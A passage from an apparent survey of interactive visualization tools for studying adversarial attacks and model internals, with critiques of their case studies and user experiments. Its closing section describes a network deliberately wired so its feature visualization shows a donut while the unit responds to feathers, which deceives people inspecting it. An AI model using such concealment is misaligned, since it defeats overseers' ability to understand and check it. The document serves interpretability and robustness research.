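Users can highlight the units whose activation increases or decreases the most. This ranking still relies on activation, so the problem with the sheepdog's ball applies here too. The connections help somewhat by showing whether a unit's signal reaches the next layer, but they don't measure the unit's effect on the final class.

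In one scenario, Das and colleagues examined attacks that make a network misclassify diamondback snakes as vine snakes. The attacked images strongly activated several units that respond to blue things, such as blue birds, which surprised the researchers because vine snakes are green. They interpreted the blue units as an indirect route to units for green leaves and green bumps, and suggested that a defence could block this route. Testing this would require switching off the blue units and repeating the attack. Das and colleagues planned to add a way to delete units, but the tool did not yet have one.

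They also compared a weak attack with a strong one. For the snakes, the limits on the L2 size were 0.1 and 0.5. The table gives the number of highlighted units that mattered to the attacked images but to neither class of normal images.

| Original and target class | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

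For the snakes, the 28 units included ones for spider legs and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that a weak attack relies on many unrelated features, a tactic they call "death by a thousand cuts". This is plausible because an attack that can change the image only slightly may have to use any feature that helps, while a stronger one can produce features of the target class.

Part of the difference between 28 and 9 could come from the photographs, because Bluff includes only those on which the attack succeeded. A weak attack should succeed on fewer photographs, probably those that the network found difficult anyway. Using only photographs on which both attacks succeeded would remove this problem. Adding random noise of the same size would show how many of the 28 units respond to almost any disturbance.

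### Measuring how vulnerable a unit is

In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticize the path extraction in AEVis and Bluff as complicated and affected by randomness. Their tool examines only the last convolutional layer, where units tend to respond to recognizable parts of objects and feed almost directly into the class scores. It ranks all the units in this layer by how vulnerable they are to a given attack.

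One way to rank them begins with the input. Suppose the network assigns the normal image $x$ to class $b$ and the attacked image to class $a$. The tool copies a small square around position $(i,j)$ from the attacked image into the normal one, which gives a mixed image $x^{(i,j)}$, and records how the probabilities change:

$$V_b(i,j) = p_b(x) - p_b\big(x^{(i,j)}\big), \qquad V_a(i,j) = p_a\big(x^{(i,j)}\big) - p_a(x)$$

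Repeating this across the image produces two maps. One shows where the attack most reduces the probability of the correct class, and the other shows where it most increases the probability of the wrong class. By default, the tool marks the top 20% of pixels in the chosen map as the vulnerable region $V$.

It then compares this region with the area that each unit responds to. To find that area, $R_k$ for unit $k$, it enlarges the unit's activation map and keeps the positions above a threshold. The unit's score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area:

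$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{|R_k \cap V|}{|R_k \cup V|}$$

In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the vulnerable region covers about 205 pixels. If a unit responds to 300 pixels and 120 of them are vulnerable, the combined area is 385 pixels and the score is 120/385, or about 0.31. A high score means the unit responds to a part of the picture where the attack does damage. It doesn't show that the unit passes the damage on, since many units may respond to the same part.

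Li and colleagues also rank units by their effect on the class scores. After the last convolutional layer, the network condenses each activation map into one number, $a_k$, and computes the logit for class $c$ as a weighted sum:

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k + \text{constant}$$

If an attack changes $a_k$ to $a_k'$ and nothing else changes, the logit changes by exactly $w_{ck}(a_k' - a_k)$. AEVis has to approximate such effects in earlier layers because the signal still passes through several nonlinear steps. Multiplying by the weight also solves the problem of the ball.

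Rankings based on a single pair of images were less stable than rankings based on whole classes. Li and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each unit's activation times its weight, from $L_b$ to $U_b$ for the correct class and from $L_a$ to $U_a$ for the wrong one. The unit's vulnerability is the gap between the two intervals:

$$BG = \begin{cases} U_a - L_b & \text{if } L_b > U_a \\ L_a - U_b & \text{if } L_a > U_b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

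For example, intervals of 2.0 to 2.6 for the correct class and 0.1 to 0.5 for the wrong one give a gap of −1.5, while overlapping intervals give 0. A large gap mainly shows that a unit behaves differently for the two classes. The tool also plots the unit's values for the selected pair of images, so the user can check whether the attack changed those values.

### Wheels, feet and ropes

Li and colleagues tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR10. It classified 8,200 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 made it misclassify all 8,200.

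The most convincing case concerns images of planes that the network classified as cars after an attack. The gap measure ranked unit 476 at one end and unit 214 at the other. Unit 476 responded to the wheels and tail of the normal plane but to nothing in the attacked version. Unit 214 did not respond to the normal plane but responded to its wheels after the attack. Other planes showed the same pattern. When the attack caused cars to be classified as planes, unit 214 stopped responding to the wheels and unit 476 started. Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses separate units for plane wheels and car wheels, and that the attack replaces one with the other.

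The reversed case is a real check, because unit 476 might not have activated on attacked cars. Some of the symmetry is automatic, though, because exchanging the two intervals in the formula reverses the sign of every gap. The same two units should therefore appear at opposite ends of the ranking.

The measure based on image regions instead found a change in where unit 403 responded. The unit responded to a cat's face in the normal picture, but to its feet after the attack made the model classify the cat as a dog. When attacked dogs were classified as cats, the response moved from the feet to the face. The unit's contribution to the score, its activation times weight, hardly changed, so the gap measure would have missed it. For the same reason, the unit probably caused little of the error, even though the shift in its response seems to explain it.

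A larger test used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The network classified 19,745 of 36,500 photographs correctly, and the attack fooled it on 12,298 of them. When the attack changed the network's prediction from boxing ring to martial arts gym, a unit that responds to the ropes became less active and one that responds to people became more active. When the prediction changed from cockpit to airplane cabin, one unit's response moved from the instrument panel to the window.

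Li and colleagues showed the tool to two research scientists who had doctorates in adversarial deep learning and were not co-authors. The team guided each expert through the prepared cases in sessions of about 90 minutes, pausing at findings that prompted comments. Both experts responded positively, but because they were guided, the sessions can't show whether they would have found the same units on their own. One expert pointed out that the region maps change only one square of the picture at a time, so they miss effects that require several parts.

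The experts also suggested two ways to test the wheel explanation. One wanted to hide the wheels during further training, so that the network would have to learn other features of cars. The other proposed pasting a car's wheels onto a plane. If this activated unit 214 and moved the prediction towards "car" without any computed noise, it would be good evidence that the unit detects car wheels and that the wheels influence the prediction. Li and colleagues do not report trying either idea.

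### Training histories and maps of weak regions

Two recent systems look at robustness more broadly. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ATVis*, follow a network through adversarial training and compare it with a normally trained one after each epoch, or pass through the training data. For every image, ATVis shows how many PGD steps it takes to change the label. It also estimates the margin, which is the distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the label changes:

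$$m(x) = \min_{\hat{x}\,:\,g(\hat{x}) = 0} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_p$$

$g(\hat{x}) = 0$ means that $\hat{x}$ lies on the boundary. If an image's margin is larger than the maximum attack size, no permitted attack can change its label. But ATVis has to search for the nearest boundary point with an attack algorithm, and if the search misses a closer point, ATVis overestimates the margin.

One expert used ATVis on CIFAR10 to study why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy jumped at epoch 100, so the expert looked at a picture of a frog and its neighbours around that time. The frog moved away from the decision boundary, but one neighbouring image had crossed the boundary by epoch 103 and was then misclassified. The expert suggested that training pushes the boundary away from some images and over others. This may well happen, but following one image can't show how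 much of the lost accuracy is due to this effect. Counting all the images that cross the boundary in each direction would give a better idea.

Another expert looked at images of cats that the adversarially trained network misclassified throughout training. One was so poor that a person could hardly recognize the cat. Another was clear, and the normally trained network nearly always classified it correctly. Such images tended to have neighbours that the network also misclassified, and the expert recommended changing their weight in training. Zhu and colleagues do not report retraining the network to test this. Both experts had also helped set the requirements for the tool.

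Any test that uses a fixed set of images can miss weaknesses that lie between them. *RobustMap* (Li and Kuang, 2025) addresses this by training a generative model on the test images. The model turns a list of numbers into a picture, and similar lists usually produce similar pictures. *RobustMap* flattens the space of all these lists, called the latent space, onto a plane and shows how robust the classifier is at each point. Users can then look for weak regions and generate new test images from them.

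Attacking a picture at every point would take too long, so Li and Kuang train another network to predict the robustness. They report that experiments support the method's usability and effectiveness. A weak region on the map could come from an error in the predicted robustness or from unrealistic generated pictures. Users can check by generating pictures from the region, looking at them, and attacking the classifier on them directly.

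### Tracing compared with moving a slider

These tools give users less control over the input than Perturber does, and most of them need more computation in advance.

| Tool | What the user can change | How fast the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Perturber | The scene and the strength of an attack | At once, but about 10 seconds for the first step of a new attack |
| AEVis (2020) | The images, the layer and the area to trace | A few minutes in advance, then about 5 seconds per trace |
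| Bluff | The pair of classes, the attack strength and the units to highlight | From stored results |
| The tool by Li and colleagues | The pair of images, the ranking and the group of units | 0.3 to 3 seconds per region map for CIFAR10, or about 3 hours in advance for 266 larger images |
| ATVis | The training method, the epoch and the image | From stored training runs |
| RobustMap | The region of generated images | Sped up by predicting robustness |

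Experts study one attacked image for a long time, so the waiting times in AEVis matter less than they would in a live display. The lack of control over the input matters more. The expert who suspected that a dark strip in the corner of the panda image had caused the monkey label could not test this in AEVis by painting over the strip and running the network again. In Perturber, a user can test a suspicion about the background by changing it within a second.

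Bluff is better than Perturber for studying attack strength because it uses attacks computed separately for each strength, which can show whether a weaker attack uses different units. Perturber's slider fades a single attack in and out, so it cannot show this.

Researchers checked new data only by looking at more examples. Li and colleagues did this most thoroughly, using other images of the same classes and attacks in the reverse direction. None of the case studies reports switching off or restoring a named unit to see whether the wrong label changes. A live tool can include such a test, since the thesis version of Perturber lets users prune units.

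The test would be easy to run on units in the last convolutional layer, because the logit formula gives the result without running the network again. A researcher could take all the attacked pictures of planes that the network labels "car", reset unit 214 to its value for the unattacked version of each picture, and count how many labels return to "plane". Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that "car" leads "plane" by 6 logits and restoring unit 214 reduces the lead by 1.5. The label would stay "car", but the researcher would know that the wheel unit accounts for a quarter of the lead. Repeating the test with randomly chosen units would show whether that share is unusually large.

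## Case studies with tools for text, graphs and vision-language models

Tools for text and graphs replace, add or delete elements such as words and links, which can't be changed gradually the way an image can. A slider can fade a dog's fur by half, but there is no halfway point between the words "pile" and "heap". A program could average the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent two words, but the result would usually match no word, so nobody could say what the right prediction for it was. Similarly, in a citation graph, one paper either cites another or doesn't. Each edit to a text or graph may also change the correct answer, not just the model's answer.

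### Swapping one word

*NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presented an early live tool for text, built by a different team from AEVis. Its model classifies the relationship between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise is "A boy ate an apple", the hypothesis "A kid ate fruit" is an entailment because it follows from the premise, "A boy ate a banana" is a contradiction, and "A boy ate a Fuji apple" is neutral because the apple may have been another kind.

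NLIZE replaces one noun or verb at a time with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, and leaves the other sentence alone. Users can also type their own changes. The tool measures the stability of a prediction as the share of altered pairs that keep the original label:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{altered pairs with the same label}}{\text{all altered pairs}}$$

If 80 of 100 altered pairs keep their label, the stability is 0.8. With only five possible swaps, one changed label gives the same score. Liu and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten swaps are unreliable.

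Over about 10,000 sentence pairs, correct predictions of entailment were much less stable than those of the other two labels. Part of this difference comes from the task, because replacing "kid" with a narrower word such as "toddler" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one. If 15 of 100 swaps do this, a perfect model would change its label 15 times and score 0.85, while a model that ignored the swapped words would score 1.0. WordNet's criteria for synonyms are also loose, so some altered sentences contain obscure words or make little sense. Someone would have to read and relabel the altered sentences before treating low stability as a weakness.

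NLIZE plots each prediction inside a triangle with one label at each corner. If the corners are at $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, and the labels have probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the point is at

$$C = p_1 C_1 + p_2 C_2 + p_3 C_3$$

Many of the unstable predictions were close to a decision boundary, for example with 52% for entailment and 48% for neutral. Others changed greatly after a tiny edit. In one pair, both sentences described a child making a snowball in a large pile of snow. Replacing "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis changed the prediction from entailment to neutral.

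### Editing the attention

The model matches words in one sentence with words in the other, and its attention matrix holds a weight for every pair. Unlike the words, these weights can vary smoothly, so NLIZE provides a slider for each weight.

In the snowball example, the model had matched "pile" and "heap" poorly. An expert raised the weight on that match, but the prediction moved only as far as the boundary between neutral and entailment. This suggests that the model represented the two words too differently before the matching step. The edit also weakened other matches, because the tool rescales each row of weights after a change, so it was not a perfectly isolated test.

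The intervention worked better on another example, in which the premise described a woman in a green jacket drinking tea and the hypothesis was that she was drinking green tea. The model had matched the two occurrences of "green" and wrongly predicted entailment. Setting the weight that links them to zero correctly changed the prediction to neutral, so the suspected cause had a measurable effect, at least for this pair of sentences. The experts who traced attacks through image classifiers never made this kind of intervention, so their explanations remained guesses. A user could check whether the effect was specific by setting a different weight to zero, such as the one linking the two occurrences of "woman".

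Users can also drag a wrong prediction to the right label and let NLIZE look for a small change to the model's weights that produces it:

$$\arg\min_{W'} \; C\,J(W') + \lVert W' - W_o \rVert_2$$

$W_o$ holds the original weights, $J$ is the loss for the new label, and $C$ sets how much correcting the label matters compared with staying close to the original weights. The user can restrict the change to any combination of three stages: the encoder, which adapts the word representations; the attention stage; and the final classifier. An expert tried all seven combinations on one sentence pair, and all of them corrected the label except changing the attention stage alone. The experts concluded that attention mainly combines meanings that other stages supply. That is plausible, but one pair is weak evidence, and a repair that works for one pair may break the predictions for others.

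Two language researchers met with the team every week for about seven months during the design. For the evaluation, Liu and colleagues recruited five other PhD students working on language processing, demonstrated the tool and gave each 30 minutes with it. The students typically entered two similar sentences, changed a word or negated the hypothesis, and looked at the result. One student found a pair where the model matched the wrong words but still gave the right label. For another pair, the label stayed wrong even after he corrected the match. Both examples are good reasons not to treat attention weights as a full explanation of a prediction.

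Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber built a related tool that removes words instead of replacing them and shows how the activations for the remaining words change in every layer. When they removed a noun, the activations changed most for words linguistically connected to it, such as a preposition. Removing words requires no list of synonyms, but a model may handle the resulting sentence badly just because it is incomplete.

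### Removing one citation

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) lets users edit a graph and see how a graph neural network responds. The network classifies each node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In Cora, one of the paper's datasets, the nodes are research papers, the links are citations and the classes are topics.

Users can add or remove nodes and links. After each edit, the tool reruns the network on the whole graph and updates the predictions. It can also rerun GNNExplainer, an algorithm that looks for the few links and features that best preserve a prediction, much as AEVis looks for a small set of units.

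In the main case study, the network misclassified paper 1536 as "Neural Networks" when its topic was "Theory". It had made the same mistake for three of the paper's four neighbours. Singh and Mukherjea guessed that these neighbours were responsible and removed the link to one of them, paper 2580. The prediction for paper 1536 changed to "Theory".

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why one link can matter so much. Suppose the network averages one score per paper, where a positive average means "Theory" and a negative one means "Neural Networks". The paper itself scores 1.5, the three misclassified neighbours score −1 each, and the remaining neighbour scores 1.

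| Link removed | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | Neural Networks |
| To any one misclassified neighbour | +0.125 | Theory |
| To the correctly classified neighbour | −0.375 | Neural Networks |

In this example, removing any of the three links to misclassified neighbours would have corrected the prediction. The same may be true of the real paper. Singh and Mukherjea say the edit confirms GNNExplainer's explanation, but GNNExplainer gave all four links almost the same importance, between 0.73 and 0.74, so its scores barely distinguished the link they removed from the others. Removing each link in turn would take only four edits and would show whether the link to paper 2580 mattered more than the rest.

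The edit probably didn't change the right answer, since a paper on theory is still about theory if it cites one fewer paper. In a graph of a molecule, however, the links are chemical bonds, and removing one gives a different molecule with different properties. In the citation graph, removing one link can also change the predictions for several other nodes, because the network has two layers and information travels two links.

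The other case study compares two kinds of graph network on CiteSeer, another citation dataset. Singh and Mukherjea write that the first network's explanation "might highlight" a broader set of neighbours and that the second often gives a sparser one. This is more a description of what a user could expect to see than a measured result. They did not run a user study, and they acknowledge that recomputing everything after each edit can cause delays on very large graphs.

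### Captions for damaged pictures

Vision-language models take images as input but produce text, which is harder to score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used *VisMoDAl*, a system presented at the IEEE VIS 2025 conference, to examine how well the captioning model BLIP-2 handles damaged images. They applied 16 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and contrast changes, at five levels of severity. Preparing the 80 damaged versions of each of the 5,000 photographs took about 12 hours, and analysing the captions took another three. Users therefore choose from stored results and can't try a new kind of damage live.

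VisMoDAl compares each caption with captions written by people. It breaks both into objects, attributes and relations, such as a car on a street, and computes an error rate for each category:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{FP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ counts the elements that match a human caption, and $FP$ counts those that don't. Human captions are incomplete, so a generated caption can correctly mention a car that none of them include. The system therefore uses CLIP to check whether each unmatched element resembles the original image, and removes it from $FP$ if it does. If three elements match and two don't, the error rate is 40%. Removing one of the two after the CLIP check lowers the rate to 25%.

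One expert, a PhD student who had not worked on the system, studied how artificial snow affected captions. The captions got worse up to severity 4, then improved slightly at severity 5. At severity 4, the error rate for relations rose from 57.9% to 72.4%. The system grouped similar failures, and the largest group contained indoor and street scenes in which the model described snow, including snow falling from a ceiling. In one picture, the model also mistook a bathtub for a sink.

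The bathtub is a clear error, but the snow is more debatable. The picture now shows white flakes, so a caption that mentions snow describes what is visible. VisMoDAl counts it as an error because both the human captions and the CLIP check are based on the undamaged photograph. Whether that score is right depends on whether the user wants captions to ignore bad weather or to describe the picture as it appears.

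The other expert, a co-author, examined changes in contrast. The model's descriptions included colour less often overall but more often for some vivid or high-contrast pictures, and one described a brown cat as white. Here too, a strong change in contrast can alter the colours a person would report.

The first expert selected 132 images from the large snow group to retrain the model. Wang and colleagues compared this selection with three others, testing each resulting model on 1,000 new images with snow at severity 4. The table gives three of their six measures of how closely the captions match those written by people, with higher scores indicating a closer match.

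| Training images | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3034 | 1.0419 | 0.1788 |
| 4,000 with snow | 0.3113 | 1.0797 | 0.1805 |
| 132 chosen at random | 0.3142 | 1.0779 | 0.1794 |
| 132 with the highest error rates | 0.3163 | 1.0754 | 0.1796 |
| 132 chosen with VisMoDAl | 0.3173 | 1.0813 | 0.1801 |

Random images gave most of the improvement that the expert's selection did. CIDEr rose by 0.0394 with the expert's images and by 0.0360 with random ones, or 91% as much. The table gives a single result for each selection, so another random draw of 132 images might have closed the gap or widened it.

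It is also odd that 4,000 images helped no more than 132. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the style of the dataset's captions, which the model could learn from any set of images in the dataset. Retraining on 132 undamaged photographs would show how much of the gain came from training on snowy images.

### Sliders for concepts

In *NLIZE*, the smooth controls were inside the model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, used the same approach with CLIP. Their tool, SemanticLens, first splits CLIP's internal representation into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each representation using a small number of active components. Ideally, each component stands for one concept, such as "woman" or "lab coat". The tool ranks components by their estimated influence on the prediction, multiplying activation by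 derivative as AEVis does for units. The user can then change the activation $a_j$ of component $j$ with a slider $m_j$ that runs from −1 to 1, and run the prediction again:

$$a_j' = a_j (1 + m_j)$$

Setting the slider to −1 turns the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles the component's activation. In one example, CLIP labels a woman "nurse" instead of "doctor", and the user lowers the "woman" component from 3.3 to 0 to see whether the label changes. Because the slider multiplies the activation, it can't introduce a concept whose activation is zero. Only one of the eight participants in the study understood how the slider worked. Most of the others thought it changed the model's weights.

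The participants were machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never altered activations in this way. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they investigated two known faults. In one, text written across a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status professions. For each fault, participants first saw only the ranked components and then received the sliders.

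All eight participants corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven mainly switched off suspicious components, while two strengthened components that supported the right answer. One participant did both, lowering the probability of "zebra" from 72% to 11% and then raising "banana" to 80%. Strengthening gives weaker evidence of what caused a mistake, because strengthening the "banana" components enough could produce that label whatever the cause.

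The sliders seem to have changed what participants based their judgement on. Before using them, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five also said, unprompted, that their evidence for a cause was limited. Three wanted further checks, such as measurements on a full test set, before trusting the results.

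Basing trust on the model's responses is an improvement, but it can still mislead users. One participant corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or finding the component responsible. A corrected label is therefore not evidence that the user understands the error.

The design also makes the change in trust hard to interpret. Everyone saw the rankings before they got the sliders, so practice could explain part of the change, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Both faults were visible in the pictures, and one participant asked for a case that people couldn't solve by looking. Three others worried that changing one component might affect others. One of them suggested displaying a score for the model's overall performance next to the slider, so that users could see how much a local repair would reduce it.

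### When one answer takes hundreds of runs

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a general design for interactive explanation software, cites research that a system must respond within about one second to avoid interrupting the user's thinking. It recommends computing the slow parts in advance, such as the example images for each component, and leaving only small queries and predictions for the live session (CLIP needs only one run to classify a picture). SemanticLens follows this plan, but the paper reports no systematic measurements of its response time.

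A language model usually needs many runs to write an answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for non-experts and uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as its example, explains that each run produces only one token, a word or piece of a word. At a hypothetical 30 milliseconds per run, a 200-token answer would take six seconds. A tool can stay responsive by showing only the probabilities for the next token or for a few fixed answers. This suits multiple-choice questions but is less useful for models that reason at length before answering, because the first token reveals little about the conclusion.

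*MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that shows a prompt as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Changing one cell can affect only the cells above it and to its right, because each token in these models uses information only from itself and earlier tokens. A program could therefore reuse the rest of the grid, so testing a changed word at the end of a long prompt would take much less computation than testing one at the beginning.

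The viewer also lets users copy a cell from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt about Japan into the same prompt about Russia. If the answer changes, the copied cell contained information that affects the answer. The test doesn't show which information, because a cell may hold many pieces at once.

Other recent tools add explanations in words or concepts. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) presents a tool that shows which concepts are active while a vision-language model answers questions about an image, and lets users modify them. ELIA, the subject of *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), uses a 72-billion-parameter model to describe what happens inside a 7-billion-parameter one. These descriptions are easier to read than activations, but the larger model can make mistakes. *DECODE* (2026) warns that tools built around automatic explanations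 are poorly suited to finding unknown failures when those explanations are unreliable.

### Models behind an interface

All these internal controls require access to the model's activations, but companies often offer their largest models only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), which reports experiments that damage individual layers, gives this lack of access as one reason for using a 13-billion-parameter open model instead of a larger proprietary one.

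Users of a closed model can still change the input and compare the outputs, which is mostly what participants in the Perturber sessions did. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) supported models running on a remote server. PromptIDE, described in *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (2022), compares variations of a prompt without needing to know what kind of language model is used. LLM Comparator, which *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) lists in its overview of such tools, shows many responses from two models side by side. AdversaFlow, which Wang and colleagues cite, is a visual system for examining the robustness of large language models.

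Comparing single responses can be misleading, because many language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and an edit to the prompt has no effect on this. If a user runs each version once, the chance that the two answers differ is

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

In 42% of such comparisons, the harmless edit would appear to have changed the answer. Perturber's users didn't face this problem because its networks always give the same output for the same picture. With a language model, the tool would have to run each prompt many times and show how often each answer occurs, which would slow down a live display. Turning off random sampling, where the interface allows it, requires fewer runs, but then the user tests a setting that other people may not use.

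Repairing a weakness is also harder from outside the model. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey of visual tools, found that tools for trained language models mainly let people edit prompts. None of the tools it covered combined prompting and training in the same workflow. A user who discovers that a closed model fails when "heap" replaces "pile" can reword the prompt or report the problem, but can't retrain the model.

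## Experiments on the people who use such displays

Case studies with these tools mostly rely on experts' own accounts of what they learned. These accounts can be sincere but wrong, as with the participant who corrected CLIP's label without recognizing the fault. To test whether a display helps people reach correct conclusions, researchers need questions with known answers and, ideally, a comparison group without the display.

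### Quiz scores and ratings for AdvEx

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, a web application that teaches adversarial attacks to people who already know some machine learning. The user sets the size of an attack with a slider and presses a button. Bars show the accuracy of two classifiers before and after the attack. Two scatterplots show images as dots, which are close together when a classifier represents the images similarly. The dots move as the attack takes effect, and a dot changes colour if the predicted class of its image changes. Clicking on a dot shows the original image, the added noise, the altered image, the class probabilities and an animated explanation of the attack.

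Twelve people from a university, all new to adversarial attacks, first took a quiz with five questions on what AdvEx teaches and four check questions on basic machine learning. After a short tutorial, they could use the tool for up to 30 minutes and spent about 16 on average. They then took a second quiz with the same nine questions and ten new ones about attacks. You et al. excluded two people who had answered fewer than half of the check questions correctly on the first quiz. The table's figures for those two were calculated from the paper's averages with and without them.

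| | First quiz | Second quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people analysed, questions on attacks | 50% | 93% |
| Ten people analysed, check questions | 85% | 83% |
| Two people excluded, questions on attacks | 60% | 73% |
| Two people excluded, check questions | 25% | 50% |

A rise of 43 points is far too large to be due to chance, even with ten people. Scores hardly changed on the check questions, which covered material that AdvEx does not teach, so the participants probably didn't improve just by taking a quiz twice or trying harder. But they had little room to improve on those questions.

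It is less clear which part of AdvEx taught the participants. The application includes a tutorial and background reading, and participants had just seen five of the questions, so they knew what to look for. Perhaps they would have learned as much from 16 minutes with a good web page. The study had no control group. You et al. argue that earlier tools such as Adversarial-Playground and Bluff cover too little for a fair comparison, and that AdvEx should supplement ordinary teaching, not replace it. These are reasons against comparing AdvEx with other tools, but a control group could still read AdvEx's own text with still pictures in place of the interactive views, which would show what the interaction adds.

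You et al. repeated their tests with all 12 participants and concluded that AdvEx works for people without a background in machine learning. However, the two participants without that background gained 13 points, compared with 43 for the others.

Participants also rated the tool highly. All 12 agreed that they had learned about attacks and would recommend the tool, with a median of 6 out of 7 for both statements. Eleven found it engaging, and the twelfth wanted to write code. They gave these ratings before the second quiz, so they judged how much they had learned without having been tested on it. The paper doesn't report whether those who felt they had learned most also scored highest.

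In the other part of the evaluation, seven specialists in adversarial attacks, six of whom had taught the subject, explored two attacks on four classifiers while thinking aloud. All of them, including two who had advised on its design, liked AdvEx and expected it to help learners. The quiz is better evidence of whether it does, since the specialists were only predicting how other people would learn. Their criticism is more useful. For example, one specialist remarked that users can't easily distinguish images misclassified because of the attack from images the classifier had already got wrong.

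The quiz measured knowledge of attacks. Finding a weakness in an unfamiliar model is a different skill, which depends partly on correctly reading the views of the model's internals.

### Predicting what excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the synthetic images called feature visualizations tell people what a unit responds to. Three of them, Judy Borowski, Robert Geirhos and Roland Zimmermann, also took part in the expert sessions for the Perturber paper, which Borowski co-wrote. A participant in those sessions who found the visualizations hard to interpret may well have already measured the problem in this study.

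On each trial, participants saw reference images for one unit of Inception-V1. These were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet. In the main condition, nine of the images excited the unit strongly and nine excited it as little as possible. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit strongly. The researchers made this choice as easy as they could by taking one new photograph from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom.

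Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Their correct answers also came almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% correct for synthetic references and 91% for photographs. Experience with CNNs made no significant difference. Results were also similar whether the researchers picked units known for clear visualizations or drew them at random, so the clear examples in publications are apparently not much easier to use than the rest.

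Perturber gives the user one synthetic image per neuron from each of two methods, and none that excite the neuron weakly. The condition most like this had a single strongly exciting image, and accuracy there was about 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses, and knows it in a share $k$ of the trials. The expected accuracy is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

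At 64%, $k$ is 0.28. Under this simple model, people could tell the answer from one synthetic image in just over a quarter of the trials, and from one photograph in just under half.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That is reasonable for most uses, but Perturber's images are renderings, some of them bare surfaces or silhouettes, and photographs might help less with those.

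### Which part of the picture matters

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell which part of an image a unit depends on. Knowing whether a unit needs a dog's muzzle, ears or fur is harder than recognizing that it responds to dogs. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

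The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the key area | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People answered 60% correctly without reference images because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. Always choosing the copy with the main object least covered scored 63%. Nine synthetic images therefore improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no images, and by about four over this fixed rule. The advantage that photographs had in the earlier study disappeared. The two first authors also took the test as experts and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

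Accuracy varied greatly between units. It was high for a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance for many others. All the patches had the same size and shape, so some probably only partly covered the decisive feature. Even so, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that synthetic images give people the special insight into causes that the images' advocates had claimed.

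This result partly favours a live tool. A Perturber user doesn't have to predict what happens when the dog's texture fades, because the activation map shows it. Explaining the change is harder. If a unit's feature visualization looks like a dog's head, that is poor evidence that the unit weakened because the head became less recognizable. Another perturbation, such as turning the head out of view while leaving the rest of the dog visible, would provide better evidence.

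### Pictures that hide what a unit does

Feature visualizations can also be deliberately deceptive. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. They started with an existing feather unit, $F$, and an existing donut unit, $D$. They then trained a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the kind of image that occurs while someone computes a feature visualization. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

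$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

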